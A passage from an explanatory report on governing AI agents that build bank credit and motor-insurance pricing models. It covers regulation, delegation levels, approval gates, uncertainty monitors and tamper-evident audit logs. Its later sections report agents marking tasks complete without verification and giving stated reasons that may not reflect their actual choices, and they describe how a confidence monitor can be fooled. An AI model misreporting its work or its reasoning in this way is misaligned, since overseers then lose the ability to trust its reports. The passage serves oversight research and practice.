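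Annex IV covers the build in much more detail than SR 26-2, but it does not expressly require a record of discarded specifications. The bank could explain why its reported specification is reasonable without mentioning the other 99. It could also ask the agent for the "rationale" for each choice, and the documentation would then look complete even if those reasons had not influenced the build.

The Act also requires the responsible persons to date and sign the test reports (Annex IV). Before the bank uses the system, it must make a signed declaration of conformity stating the signatory's name and function. Unlike an actuary's sign-off, this declaration makes the *provider* responsible for compliance, and the company pays any fines for breaching its duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not specify what the signatory must check before signing.

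Three other articles deal with the system once it is in use:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

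An Article 12 log would record that the credit model scored a particular applicant in March, but it need not record that the agent tried four definitions of default while building the model the previous autumn. Similarly, Article 14 describes in some detail what a loan officer must be able to do when the model recommends a refusal, but there is no equivalent list for the validator who reviews the agent's build.

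### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and is not limited to specific industries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

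It isn't always obvious which step is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused one applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender would not know how the score worked.

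The bank that refuses everyone above 8% is an easier case, since the same company calculates the probability and refuses the loan. Suppose it asks loan officers to confirm each refusal, and they disagree with the model in two cases out of 100. They might agree with the rest because the model is good, or because they barely look. The court did not say what rate of agreement would show that a lender draws "strongly" on a score, but after SCHUFA the bank cannot safely assume that the officers' confirmations take its refusals outside Article 22.

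The organisation also cannot rely on the sign-off of the model. Article 22 concerns the decision about each applicant, and a validator who approved the model in January takes no part in refusing a loan in June. The refusal would still be fully automated, even if the validator had carefully reviewed every choice the agent made.

A later ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), concerns the explanation that an applicant can demand. A phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The bank could not meet this duty with a plausible story that the agent wrote afterwards. The duty covers how the model used the applicant's data to reach the result, but probably not why the agent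 preferred this model to the other 99.

Article 22 might also apply to the overcharged drivers, though their case is weaker. They could all buy insurance, and paying $700 instead of $550 may not be a significant enough effect. European data protection authorities give the example of prices so high that they effectively shut a person out of a service. A driver who could no longer afford compulsory motor insurance would have a much stronger case.

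### A named senior manager in Britain

British regulators have decided against special rules for AI in finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, their position is that existing frameworks already apply, including the one on model risk. That framework is supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in May 2024 and has five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

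SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, and it applies only to banks and similar firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude agents. One expectation is that each firm gives a senior manager overall responsibility for its model-risk framework.

The senior manager's personal duty is binding. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can take action against a senior manager if they prove that the firm broke a requirement, that she was responsible for the relevant activity, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

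The PRA enforced a closely related rule of conduct in 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main technology supplier properly. He had not obtained enough assurance about other people's work. He did not write the faulty system himself, just as the insurer's executive did not choose the postcode feature.

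The senior managers regime also covers insurers, so at a British motor insurer this duty would apply to the executive who set the three-hour limit. It would also apply to the actuary if she were chief actuary, which is a senior management function. Addleshaw Goddard think a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility for AI in her own area by pointing to colleagues who run IT or risk. But the regulator would first have to show that the insurer had broken a requirement, and a bad premium isn't necessarily a breach.

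The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026. The paper gives examples of what the FCA considers good and bad practice but makes no new rules. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), senior managers must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area, but the FCA does not expect them to know every technical detail. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that this left gaps in their records.

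The FCA has also warned that firms can rely too much on manual checks, which give false comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If reviewers keep catching the same kind of fault, the firm should consider changing the system. For the insurer, that could mean removing the pricing manager's opinion from the brief instead of asking the actuary to detect its effects.

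In late November the UK's FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for companies that develop or deploy agentic products in finance. It also plans a framework for agentic finance, which The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes as covering an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Those topics suit an agent that makes payments better than one that builds models.

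### American insurers, Singapore and India

American motor insurers answer mainly to state regulators. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for the AI systems they use in regulated activities, including pricing. Senior managers should be responsible for the programme and answer to the board. Insurers should also be ready to show examiners how they developed, tested and validated their predictive models, and their vendor contracts should include audit rights where appropriate.

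The bulletin is guidance on existing law, which is binding. State laws generally forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and in many states an insurer must file its motor rates with the regulator. A 40% surcharge in districts where drivers claim 10% more often could break these laws even if the insurer had a perfect AI programme. Colorado also has a binding governance regulation, which it extended to private motor insurers in 2025. It applies to models that use outside consumer data, so it could apply to the postcode feature if the agent drew on such data.

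In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises both banks and insurers. In principles published in 2018, it asked firms to have an appropriate internal authority approve the use of AI in decisions, and held them accountable for models they buy as well as those they build. In November 2025 it consulted on fuller guidelines that explicitly include AI agents. Under the proposal, firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the AI's life. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS rates the firm's risk.

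Singapore also has a voluntary framework specifically for agents, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, set checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions, and audit whether that human oversight works. The audit is sensible because a firm that never tests its reviewers does not know how many errors they miss.

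The Reserve Bank of India's draft of August 2024 covers models that lenders use in credit decisions. It would require a board-approved policy, documentation of the model's assumptions, and independent validation before use and regularly afterwards. Its language is firmer than that of SR 26-2. The draft would apply to a credit model built by an agent, since it makes no exception for how the lender developed the model. It would not apply to the motor insurer, which has a different regulator.

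| Instrument | Status | Bank's credit model | Motor-insurance model | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance | Yes, but not the agent that built it | No | The bank |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if it counts as an AI system | No | Provider and deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Binding | Yes, if refusals are in effect automatic | Only if the price affects the driver significantly | The company that decides |
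| SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectations | Yes, at banks that model their own capital | No | The bank, through a senior manager |
| Senior managers' duty (UK) | Binding | Yes | Yes | An individual |
| NAIC bulletin (US) | Guidance on binding state law | No | Yes | The insurer |
| MAS proposal of 2025 (Singapore) | Guidelines | Yes | Yes | The institution |
| Reserve Bank draft of 2024 (India) | Draft | Yes | No | The lender |

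### What the reviewer has to do

The regimes have more in common than their differing legal status suggests. None lets a company pass its responsibility to an agent or a vendor. Almost all call for more scrutiny where a mistake would do more harm, and most call for someone with real authority to be able to question the model.

Regulators and AI laws describe the human reviewer mainly by her qualities. SR 26-2 calls for expertise, independence and influence, and Article 26 of the AI Act calls for competence, training and authority. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, examiners may consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The motor actuary has the expertise and can refuse to sign, but she lacks time and cannot see the agent's search. Of these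 texts, only the OCC's framework comes close to covering those problems.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the details open. A fixed procedure for reviewing a credit scorecard would soon be out of date, and a reviewer with a checklist may stop thinking once she has completed it. But if neither the regulator nor the profession's standards specify the review, the company decides what the reviewer sees and how long she may take, and at the insurer that decision belongs to the executive who has a deadline to meet.

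The British duty gives her a personal reason to decide carefully. If the insurer's use of the model broke a requirement, a regulator could ask her to justify the three-hour limit. Because she set that limit, saying that the actuary signed the model off would be a poor answer. In most of the other regimes, only the company would have to respond.

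## Which decisions may be delegated to an agent?

Delegation means giving an agent authority to make a class of decisions without asking first. The motor insurer unintentionally delegated almost the whole build. Its executive decided how long the review would take, but nobody specified which choices the agent could make. The brief asked for a claim-frequency model and set no limits, so the agent settled all 60 judgement points itself.

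### Being right and being allowed

Being likely to choose well is different from having the authority to choose. Managers tend to link the two because an analyst who is usually right earns more freedom. Suppose the agent picks class boundaries that every later test supports. It has still decided which drivers pay more, and the insurer may have wanted a person to decide that. If the actuary picks a poor rule for outliers, she has made a mistake, but within her authority.

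*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds this distinction into a formal theory. An agent's mandate sets a range of permitted behaviour, regardless of how the agent makes its choices. The theory measures the loss from a poor choice inside that range and treats any choice outside it as a violation of authority, even if the choice is correct.

Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a language model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak one can hold broad credentials. A better test score gives the insurer a reason to delegate more decisions to an agent, but only those that have a right answer to score against. The insurer can't use accuracy to decide whether to count an accident that was the other driver's fault, because the answer depends on what the insurer wants the model for.

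### Two scales of delegation

*Who Signs the Opinion?* proposes five levels of delegation for actuarial work. The last column applies them to the motor model.

| Level | What the software does | Motor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out calculations that the actuary has fully specified | Fits coefficients for 12 features she chose |
| 1 | Drafts text or code under her continuous direction | Writes code to join policy and claims records |
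| 2 | Runs the whole analysis but stops at every judgement point for a human decision | Asks before dropping any outliers |
| 3 | Runs the whole analysis, judgements included, and a person reviews the finished product before use | Hands over a model and 60 logged choices |
| 4 | Sends its output into use without item-by-item review, subject only to occasional checks | Puts new premiums on sale overnight |

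The insurer's agent works at Level 3. The preprint takes its examples from reserving, and it has not tested the scale on working systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more general scale, also with five levels. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an *observer* can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot steer it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls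 at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues' scale measures how involved a person is while the agent works, while the preprint's scale measures who makes the judgements and whether anyone checks the result before use. The insurer's agent is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because the actuary had no part in the build until it was over, but it is only at Level 3 on the preprint's scale. Both ratings would be the same if she had spent three weeks reviewing the finished model.

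The preprint's scale is more informative for a signer because it concerns the review she is signing for. Feng's scale suits an agent that makes payments, because each action takes effect immediately and may leave no finished product to review.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. But the test they propose for assigning an autonomy level partly undoes this separation. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a set accuracy threshold, and the level depends on how much help it needed. The test is useful for measuring whether the agent can do the work alone, but the insurer would still have to decide whether to let it.

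### Sorting the insurer's decisions

Both scales rate a system or its output as a whole, but the 60 choices in one build don't all need the same treatment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists 11 characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Four of them matter most for the motor model: how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake is reversible, how easy the result is to check, and how far success depends on preference.

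Model settings, such as tree depth, are the easiest decisions to delegate, because the agent can test several values on data it did not use for fitting and the actuary can rerun the test. The choice of target, the quantity the model predicts, is the hardest to delegate, because it depends on the insurer's purpose and every later step depends on it.

The share of records an agent excludes is a poor guide to how much the exclusions matter. Suppose the data cover 100,000 policies for a year each, with 8,000 claims, and the agent drops 3,000 policies that account for 1,600 of those claims. Dropping this 3% of records lowers average claim frequency from 0.080 to 0.066, or by about 18%. If nobody corrects for this, the insurer will charge everyone too little.

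Reversibility depends on timing. Before launch, the insurer can undo any choice by rerunning the build. After launch it can correct the formula and refund the drivers it overcharged, but it usually can't collect more from those it undercharged, and some of the overcharged drivers will have left. A sensible division for the motor insurer might look like this:

| Decision | Materiality | Reversibility | Who decides | Evidence needed |
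|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target definition | High, since it affects every premium | Easy before the build; later changes mean starting again | The actuary, before the agent starts | A written definition, and claim counts under each alternative |
| Exclusions | Possibly high, even for few records | Easy until launch if the insurer keeps the records | The agent for exact duplicates; the actuary for any record with a claim | Claims removed, and results with the records put back |
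| Postcode feature | High, with a 40% surcharge at stake | Refunds are possible, but some drivers will have left | The actuary, with someone from outside the pricing team | The range of effects across specifications, a rerun with a neutral brief, and a check on what postcode stands for |
| Model settings | Usually low within agreed limits | Easy before launch | The agent, within those limits | Accuracy on data kept out of the fitting |
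| Class boundaries | High for drivers near a boundary | Easy before launch; refunds afterwards | The accountable executive, on the actuary's advice | How many drivers would change class under other boundaries, and what they would pay |

The executive decides the class boundaries because they are partly a commercial choice about who pays what. Statistics can show how much risk differs between two drivers, but not how many classes the insurer should sell. Which decisions the agent may make also depends on the case. If a tree depth changes premiums by 20% in one district, it is no longer a routine setting, and the agent should no longer be allowed to choose it.

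### Permissions, gates and revocation

Such a table changes little unless something enforces it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that access-control software can check. These can apply only under certain conditions, expire at a set time, require approval from several people, or limit how many times one agent may pass its authority to another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and who can revoke the permission early if the agent misbehaves. The insurer could similarly let its agent remove exact duplicates, up to 0.5% of the records, until the end of the month.

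Such limits are easier to enforce on an agent's access to data than on its reasoning. *Overlaying Governance* concedes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and more practical to control which resources it can reach. Software can block the postcode column, but it can't as easily stop an agent that has the claims table from redefining a claim, which takes one line of ordinary code. The insurer can avoid this problem by supplying a finished column of claim counts and withholding the raw table.

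An *approval gate* halts the build until somebody decides, like the checkpoints in Singapore's framework for agents. The insurer should list its gates itself because, as Feng and colleagues note, an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. The gate for the target should come at the start, since changing the target on the last day wastes all the work done after it was chosen.

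An approval gate does little if whoever proposes a decision also approves it. The pricing manager who praised postcode in the brief shouldn't approve the postcode feature, and neither should the agent that found it. A second agent could check the first agent's arithmetic but may not judge its choices reliably. In *Agentic Artifact Creation*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 259 works on agents that build software, video and other products, and warned that AI judges may add little independent evidence if they share the builder's preferences or blind spots. For example, Gao and Xiao's OpenAI agents nearly all measured trading volume the same way, so they would probably have approved one another's choice.

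The insurer also needs the right to revoke an agent's authority. Tomašev and colleagues recommend automatically cancelling an agent's permissions, and any it has passed to other agents, if its record suddenly worsens or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. This would stop the agent from building another model, but the last one it built would continue to set premiums. Someone therefore needs separate authority to withdraw that model and return to last year's rates, preferably without needing the pricing manager's approval.

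### Escalation when confidence is low

Gates cover only the decisions the insurer anticipated. For other decisions, the agent could refer the choice to a person whenever its uncertainty is high, but this requires a measure of uncertainty that rises when the work is going wrong.

Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, tried to build one for insurance risk modelling. In their system, four agents prepare the data, build a model that predicts claims, review the work and explain the result. The measure starts from the way language models produce text, which is one small unit, or token, at a time, each with a probability. For an answer of L tokens, the researchers calculate:

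q = exp[(1/L) × sum of ln(probability of each token)]

The value q is a kind of average probability. It is close to 1 when each token was very likely given the ones before it, which can happen even when the text is wrong. The method therefore uses earlier runs to convert q into an estimated chance that the step succeeded. It then combines the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each step's chance of success depends on the others. The job counts as successful only if the model, the review of it and the explanation all succeed.

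In one example, most steps had a certainty of about 80%, but the whole workflow had only 55%. Most of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since three independent steps at 80% would all succeed only 51% of the time. An actuary who saw "80%" beside every step could easily be overconfident in the finished model.

The researchers then ran the system with three small language models, ten times each on the original data and once on each of 20 altered datasets. The alterations included missing values, random noise and a shifted mix of policyholders.

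| Language model | Altered datasets it flagged | Confidence on original data | Confidence on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 60.1% | 58.3% |

Average prediction error rose by 17% to 21% on the altered data, while confidence changed by less than two percentage points. The system with the highest confidence also caught the fewest problems. An insurer that escalated only low-confidence work would have reviewed that system's work least often.

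The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Confidence in the whole workflow was 59.2% when all the agents ran at the default temperature and 87.1% when they all ran at a low one. If the insurer's rule were to call the actuary whenever confidence fell below 70%, somebody could stop the calls by lowering the temperature, without improving the data. A low temperature makes an agent's output more consistent, but the agent may make the same mistake each time.

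Custers and Aslansefat present their network as a monitor and say it does not prove that the output is correct. They suggest that unusual scores could prompt a human review, but they did not test this. They chose language models small enough to run on a local machine, so larger models may give better warnings.

On this evidence, confidence shouldn't be the only trigger. The insurer could also measure the model itself and require the agent to stop if the postcode coefficient varies by more than 0.10 between specifications, or if an exclusion changes average claim frequency by more than 1%. The first rule would probably have caught the postcode feature, whose effect was weak in early specifications and 0.34 in the final one. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and these rules won't catch a fault that every specification shares.

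### Sixty approvals in three hours

Suppose the insurer cautiously moves to Level 2, where the actuary must approve every judgement point before the agent continues. She still has only three minutes for each one. If nine of them need 20 minutes each, she has no time left for the other 51. These figures also hold only if she never rejects a decision. If she rejects the outlier rule, the agent has to refit the model, and many of the later choices come back to her for a second decision. This extra work gives her a reason not to reject choices.

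Each request arrives with a recommended option. The first dozen look sensible, and checking one takes much longer than accepting it. By the thirtieth she is accepting them without checking, and the insurer ends up with a record of 60 human approvals. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may start to approve them without proper checks. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework for agents, raises a related concern about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable.

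Deadlines can make this worse. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) asks whether stakeholders will keep their expectations constant once AI cuts a task from half a day to an hour, or whether service commitments will "quietly tighten". An executive who sees 60 approvals completed comfortably in three hours may allow only two hours next time.

*Who Signs the Opinion?* therefore recommends classifying a system by what happens in practice. If any judgement reaches the finished product without an explicit human decision, the system is at Level 3 or above, regardless of the insurer's policy. The preprint predicts that the most common error will be claiming Level 2 for a system at Level 3. It suggests monitoring the number of decisions per hour of review, which is 20 for the motor actuary. If she accepts everything on sight and then signs the finished model without further review,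 the agent is effectively at Level 4.

One of the preprint's remedies is a minimum review time. With a ten-minute minimum, reviewing all 60 points would take at least ten hours, so the executive would have to allow more time or send the actuary fewer decisions. But a minimum doesn't ensure that the actuary reviews the decisions, since she could meet it by leaving the window open while she answers email.

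Sending the actuary fewer decisions is more promising. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting low-stakes or low-uncertainty work proceed smoothly and requiring effort, such as a written justification, for the rest. Suppose the agent settles 48 routine points within set limits and refers 12 to her. If she spends half an hour sampling the 48, she could give each of the 12 referred points 12.5 minutes, or give postcode half an hour and the other 11 about 11 minutes each. Some errors among the 48 would get through, but she was approving most of those points on sight under the old arrangement.

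### How much to delegate

The first argument for delegating more is cost. At the prices Miao and colleagues paid, an agent's analysis costs far less than an hour of an actuary's time, so human review quickly becomes the most expensive part of a build. The savings may be delayed, since the Society of Actuaries Research Institute expects more review work in the early stages.

Consistency is a second argument for delegation, though it applies mainly to decisions already written down as rules. An agent can apply a written exclusion rule to every record, while a tired analyst may apply it inconsistently. Gao and Xiao found that agents disagree with one another when they have no such rule.

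People can also make the result worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may happen when the information is too complex for the user to understand, though they offer no measurements. This is plausible when an actuary overrides one interaction among hundreds in a boosted-tree model, but much less plausible when the actuary decides how to define a claim.

But wider delegation can erode the skills that review depends on. Tomašev and colleagues describe a familiar paradox of automation, in which people hand over routine work and then lack the experience to handle the difficult cases left to them. An actuary who has never cleaned claims data may not realise that the policy with four claims belongs to a courier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do, but this takes time and is therefore easy to cut. They also warn that many firms could come to depend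 on the same few language models. If so, a recurring flaw in one model could affect prices across a whole market.

Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation" for deciding when to extend an agent's authority. An organisation should widen what an agent may do only where it has evidence that it can trace the agent's actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover from them and keep suitable human control. They call this a heuristic, not a law. For the insurer, the obvious evidence would be the agent's record of approvals. That record needs careful interpretation, because 200 accepted exclusions in a row could mean either that the agent is reliable enough to make them alone or that the actuary has stopped reading them.

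### Where actuaries are scarce

The pressure to delegate is greatest in countries with few actuaries. According to *Who Signs the Opinion?*, many African insurance markets have few qualified actuaries for the number of licensed insurers, while newer laws require more valuations. An agent at Level 3 could let one actuary serve companies that would otherwise have nobody. The preprint warns that the same shortage may push insurers, and perhaps regulators, towards Level 4. It argues instead for making safeguards a condition of licensing such systems, because these markets have the fewest other people who could notice a mistake. Several of these countries are drafting their first AI rules for insurance and could include delegation levels before companies have existing systems to defend.

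Strict conditions have a drawback that the preprint doesn't cover. If a small insurer with no actuary can't use a lightly reviewed model, it may copy a competitor's prices instead, and the delay could leave its customers worse off. That is a fair argument for letting the insurer use the agent, but it doesn't justify a signature implying a review that never took place.

A supervisor or professional body might save actuaries time by settling common questions once for the whole market, such as what counts as a claim and which records an insurer may exclude. If common rules covered eight of the 12 decisions that the agent refers to an actuary, she would have more than half an hour for each of the other four. A mistake in those rules would affect every insurer that followed them, so the country's few actuaries would need to review the rules more carefully than they review any single model.

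## What must the audit trail record?

However the insurer divides decisions between its agent and its actuary, it will sometimes have to find out later who decided what. When the postcode overcharge is discovered, a year after the build, the analyst may have left and the vendor may have replaced the language model. The insurer then depends on its audit trail, the record from which a reviewer can reconstruct each decision, who or what made it, and on what evidence.

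Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical case in which a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Without an audit trail, investigators have to work out which version was running, and who had approved it, from software logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single chronological record that includes approvals and waivers alongside the technical data. Tools for tracking experiments already save settings and scores, but often omit who approved a change and why.

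Their framework covers a language model from training to deployment. The audit trail for a pricing model needs a different list of events, because an agent makes most of the decisions within a single build.

### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct a build

- **Data.** The trail should hold a fingerprint of the exact table the agent used. This is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single digit. A fingerprint can identify the data but not restore them, so the insurer must also keep a copy.
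- **Software.** This means the versions of the code, the statistical library, the agent and its language model, along with settings such as temperature and the full brief.
- **Specifications.** The reviewer needs the settings and results of all 100, in the order the agent fitted them.
- **Choices.** For each judgement point, the trail should show the options, the one chosen, and who or what chose it.
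- **Approvals and overrides.** These should show what the reviewer had seen as well as what she decided.
- **Results.** These include tests that failed or crashed.

These entries form the execution record, and the software around the agent should write them automatically during the build as far as possible. An agent's summary may leave out a crashed test, but the program that ran the test can log the crash without the agent's help.

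Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute for a record of what it did, because the agent may make different choices and the vendor may no longer offer that version of the language model.

For the postcode feature, a complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 41 of 60; 14 March, 10:42 |
| Decision | Whether to use postcode, and in what form |
| Data | Claims table, version 7; 97,000 policies after exclusions; fingerprint 9f3c… |
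| Software | Agent 3.2; language model of 2 February; pricing code 118; statistics library 5.1; temperature 0.7 |
| Brief | Full text, including "postcode is obviously a strong predictor" |
| Specifications tried, in order | No postcode (8); population density (22), coefficients 0.04 to 0.09; area's past claims, all years (31), 0.08 to 0.17; past claims, last three years (27), 0.15 to 0.26; the same with regrouped postcodes (12), 0.24 to 0.34 |
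| Choice | Specification 97: past claims, last three years, regrouped postcodes |
| Chosen by | The agent, without asking |
| Result | Coefficient 0.34, which adds 40% for 5,000 drivers; full output in file 5be2… |
| Checks | Accuracy on held-out data: ran, passed. Stability by year: did not run |
| Agent's stated reason (unverified) | "Past claims capture local traffic better than density does" |
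| Review | 16 March: the actuary approved after three minutes, having seen only specification 97; no changes |
| Fingerprints | Previous entry 41d8…; this entry c27e… |

The review happened two days after the choice, so a working log would record it as a separate entry that refers back to this one. A reader can see at once that the coefficient rose each time the agent changed its approach, which is a reason to ask questions but not proof of bias.

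### How a hash chain exposes alterations

Somebody at the insurer might later want to change that entry, for example to hide how many specifications the agent tried. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function is the calculation that produces a fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's own contents and on the fingerprint before it:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

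*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) uses this design for a log of coding agents' work, with the standard hash function SHA-256. A much weaker function can illustrate the design. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and returns the remainder as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 100 to 10 |
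|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records dropped | 3,000 | 0 + 3,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Specifications fitted | 100 | 31 × 9 + 100 | 379 | 289 |
| Postcode coefficient, in hundredths | 34 | 31 × 379 + 34 | 816 | 20 |

If the forger changes only the 100, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 289 where the log has 379. The forger could also replace every later fingerprint to make the whole file consistent, but the final fingerprint would then be 20 instead of 816. The insurer should therefore give the original final fingerprint to somebody outside the pricing team as soon as the build ends, so that they can detect the change.

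With only 997 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find another entry that also gives 379. SHA-256 has so many that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, Level 1 allows additions but no deletions or reordering, and Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let outsiders check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

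None of these levels can show that the entries were complete or true when the system wrote them. If the agent fits 130 specifications but the log records only 100, or if an entry falsely states that the agent tested stability by year, the chain will still pass every check. The insurer can reduce the risk of missing entries by running every model fit through one program and comparing that program's count with the log, though this will miss any fits run outside the program.

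### Five dimensions of auditability

An intact log may still be useless if it lacks the right fields. Nian and colleagues identify five properties and argue that an auditor needs all of them to reach a defensible verdict. The last column applies them to the postcode feature.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the insurer's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a model fit but not the settings or the result |
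| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out the retries after the early, weak effects |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | It doesn't record how many claims each exclusion removed |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the person who put the remark in the brief |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a trace |

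On the third dimension, an agent can comply with a rule, break it, or leave a log that doesn't show which it did. Suppose the insurer requires the actuary's approval before the agent drops any record with a claim. If the log gives only the number of dropped records, nobody can use it to check compliance, however many other entries it holds. The insurer therefore has to write its rules before it designs the log.

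The framework covers only rules that software can check. It can handle "the actuary approves any exclusion that removes a claim" but not "postcode must not stand in for income".

Nian and colleagues also tested whether such logging slows an agent down. Their program intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules, and writes a signed, chained entry. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so logging 100 actions would add less than a second. The evidence comes from the team's own tools, and they have not fully audited a working system. Still, the result suggests that logging is not too slow for a build that takes hours.

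### Work that agents mark as complete

A log should also separate an agent's claim to have finished a task from evidence that it did. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, measured this difference in 45 real coding-agent sessions between April and October 2026. They divided the work into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and looked for any check after the agent's last code change. Both formal tests and running the changed program counted as checks.

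An estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without a check, with an uncertainty range of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do list items that the agent marked complete after making edits, 186 (57.8%) had no check in between.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the classifier put the unverified share at 42.1%, partly because it missed informal checks. After several revisions, the figure fell to 25.1%, and a correction for remaining errors gave the final estimate. All the sessions came from the first author's computer, and he also audited the classifier, so the rates may not apply to other people or to pricing work. They may also overstate how much work was verified, because the classifier detected only that a check had run, not whether the code passed.

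Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would show all 3,548 as done. The insurer's log should therefore record that the agent asked for 3,000 exclusions and, separately, that the software removed 3,000 records.

### Why an agent's reasons are not proof

The postcode entry labels the agent's stated reason as unverified because it may not match what produced the choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can also vary between runs on the same input, so the actuary could ask twice why the agent regrouped the postcodes and get two different answers.

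The 2023 experiment whose sample answers were always (A) was an early sign of the problem. Other researchers tampered with the reasoning text that Claude models wrote before answering, cutting it short or adding mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the text probably had little to do with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the strength of the link between the text and the answer varied substantially between tasks. Anthropic's 2025 report found the same problem in models trained to reason at length.

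More recent evidence is more favourable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. A language model first classified a person from a short description, for example by whether she earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would classify a similar person, both with and without seeing the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

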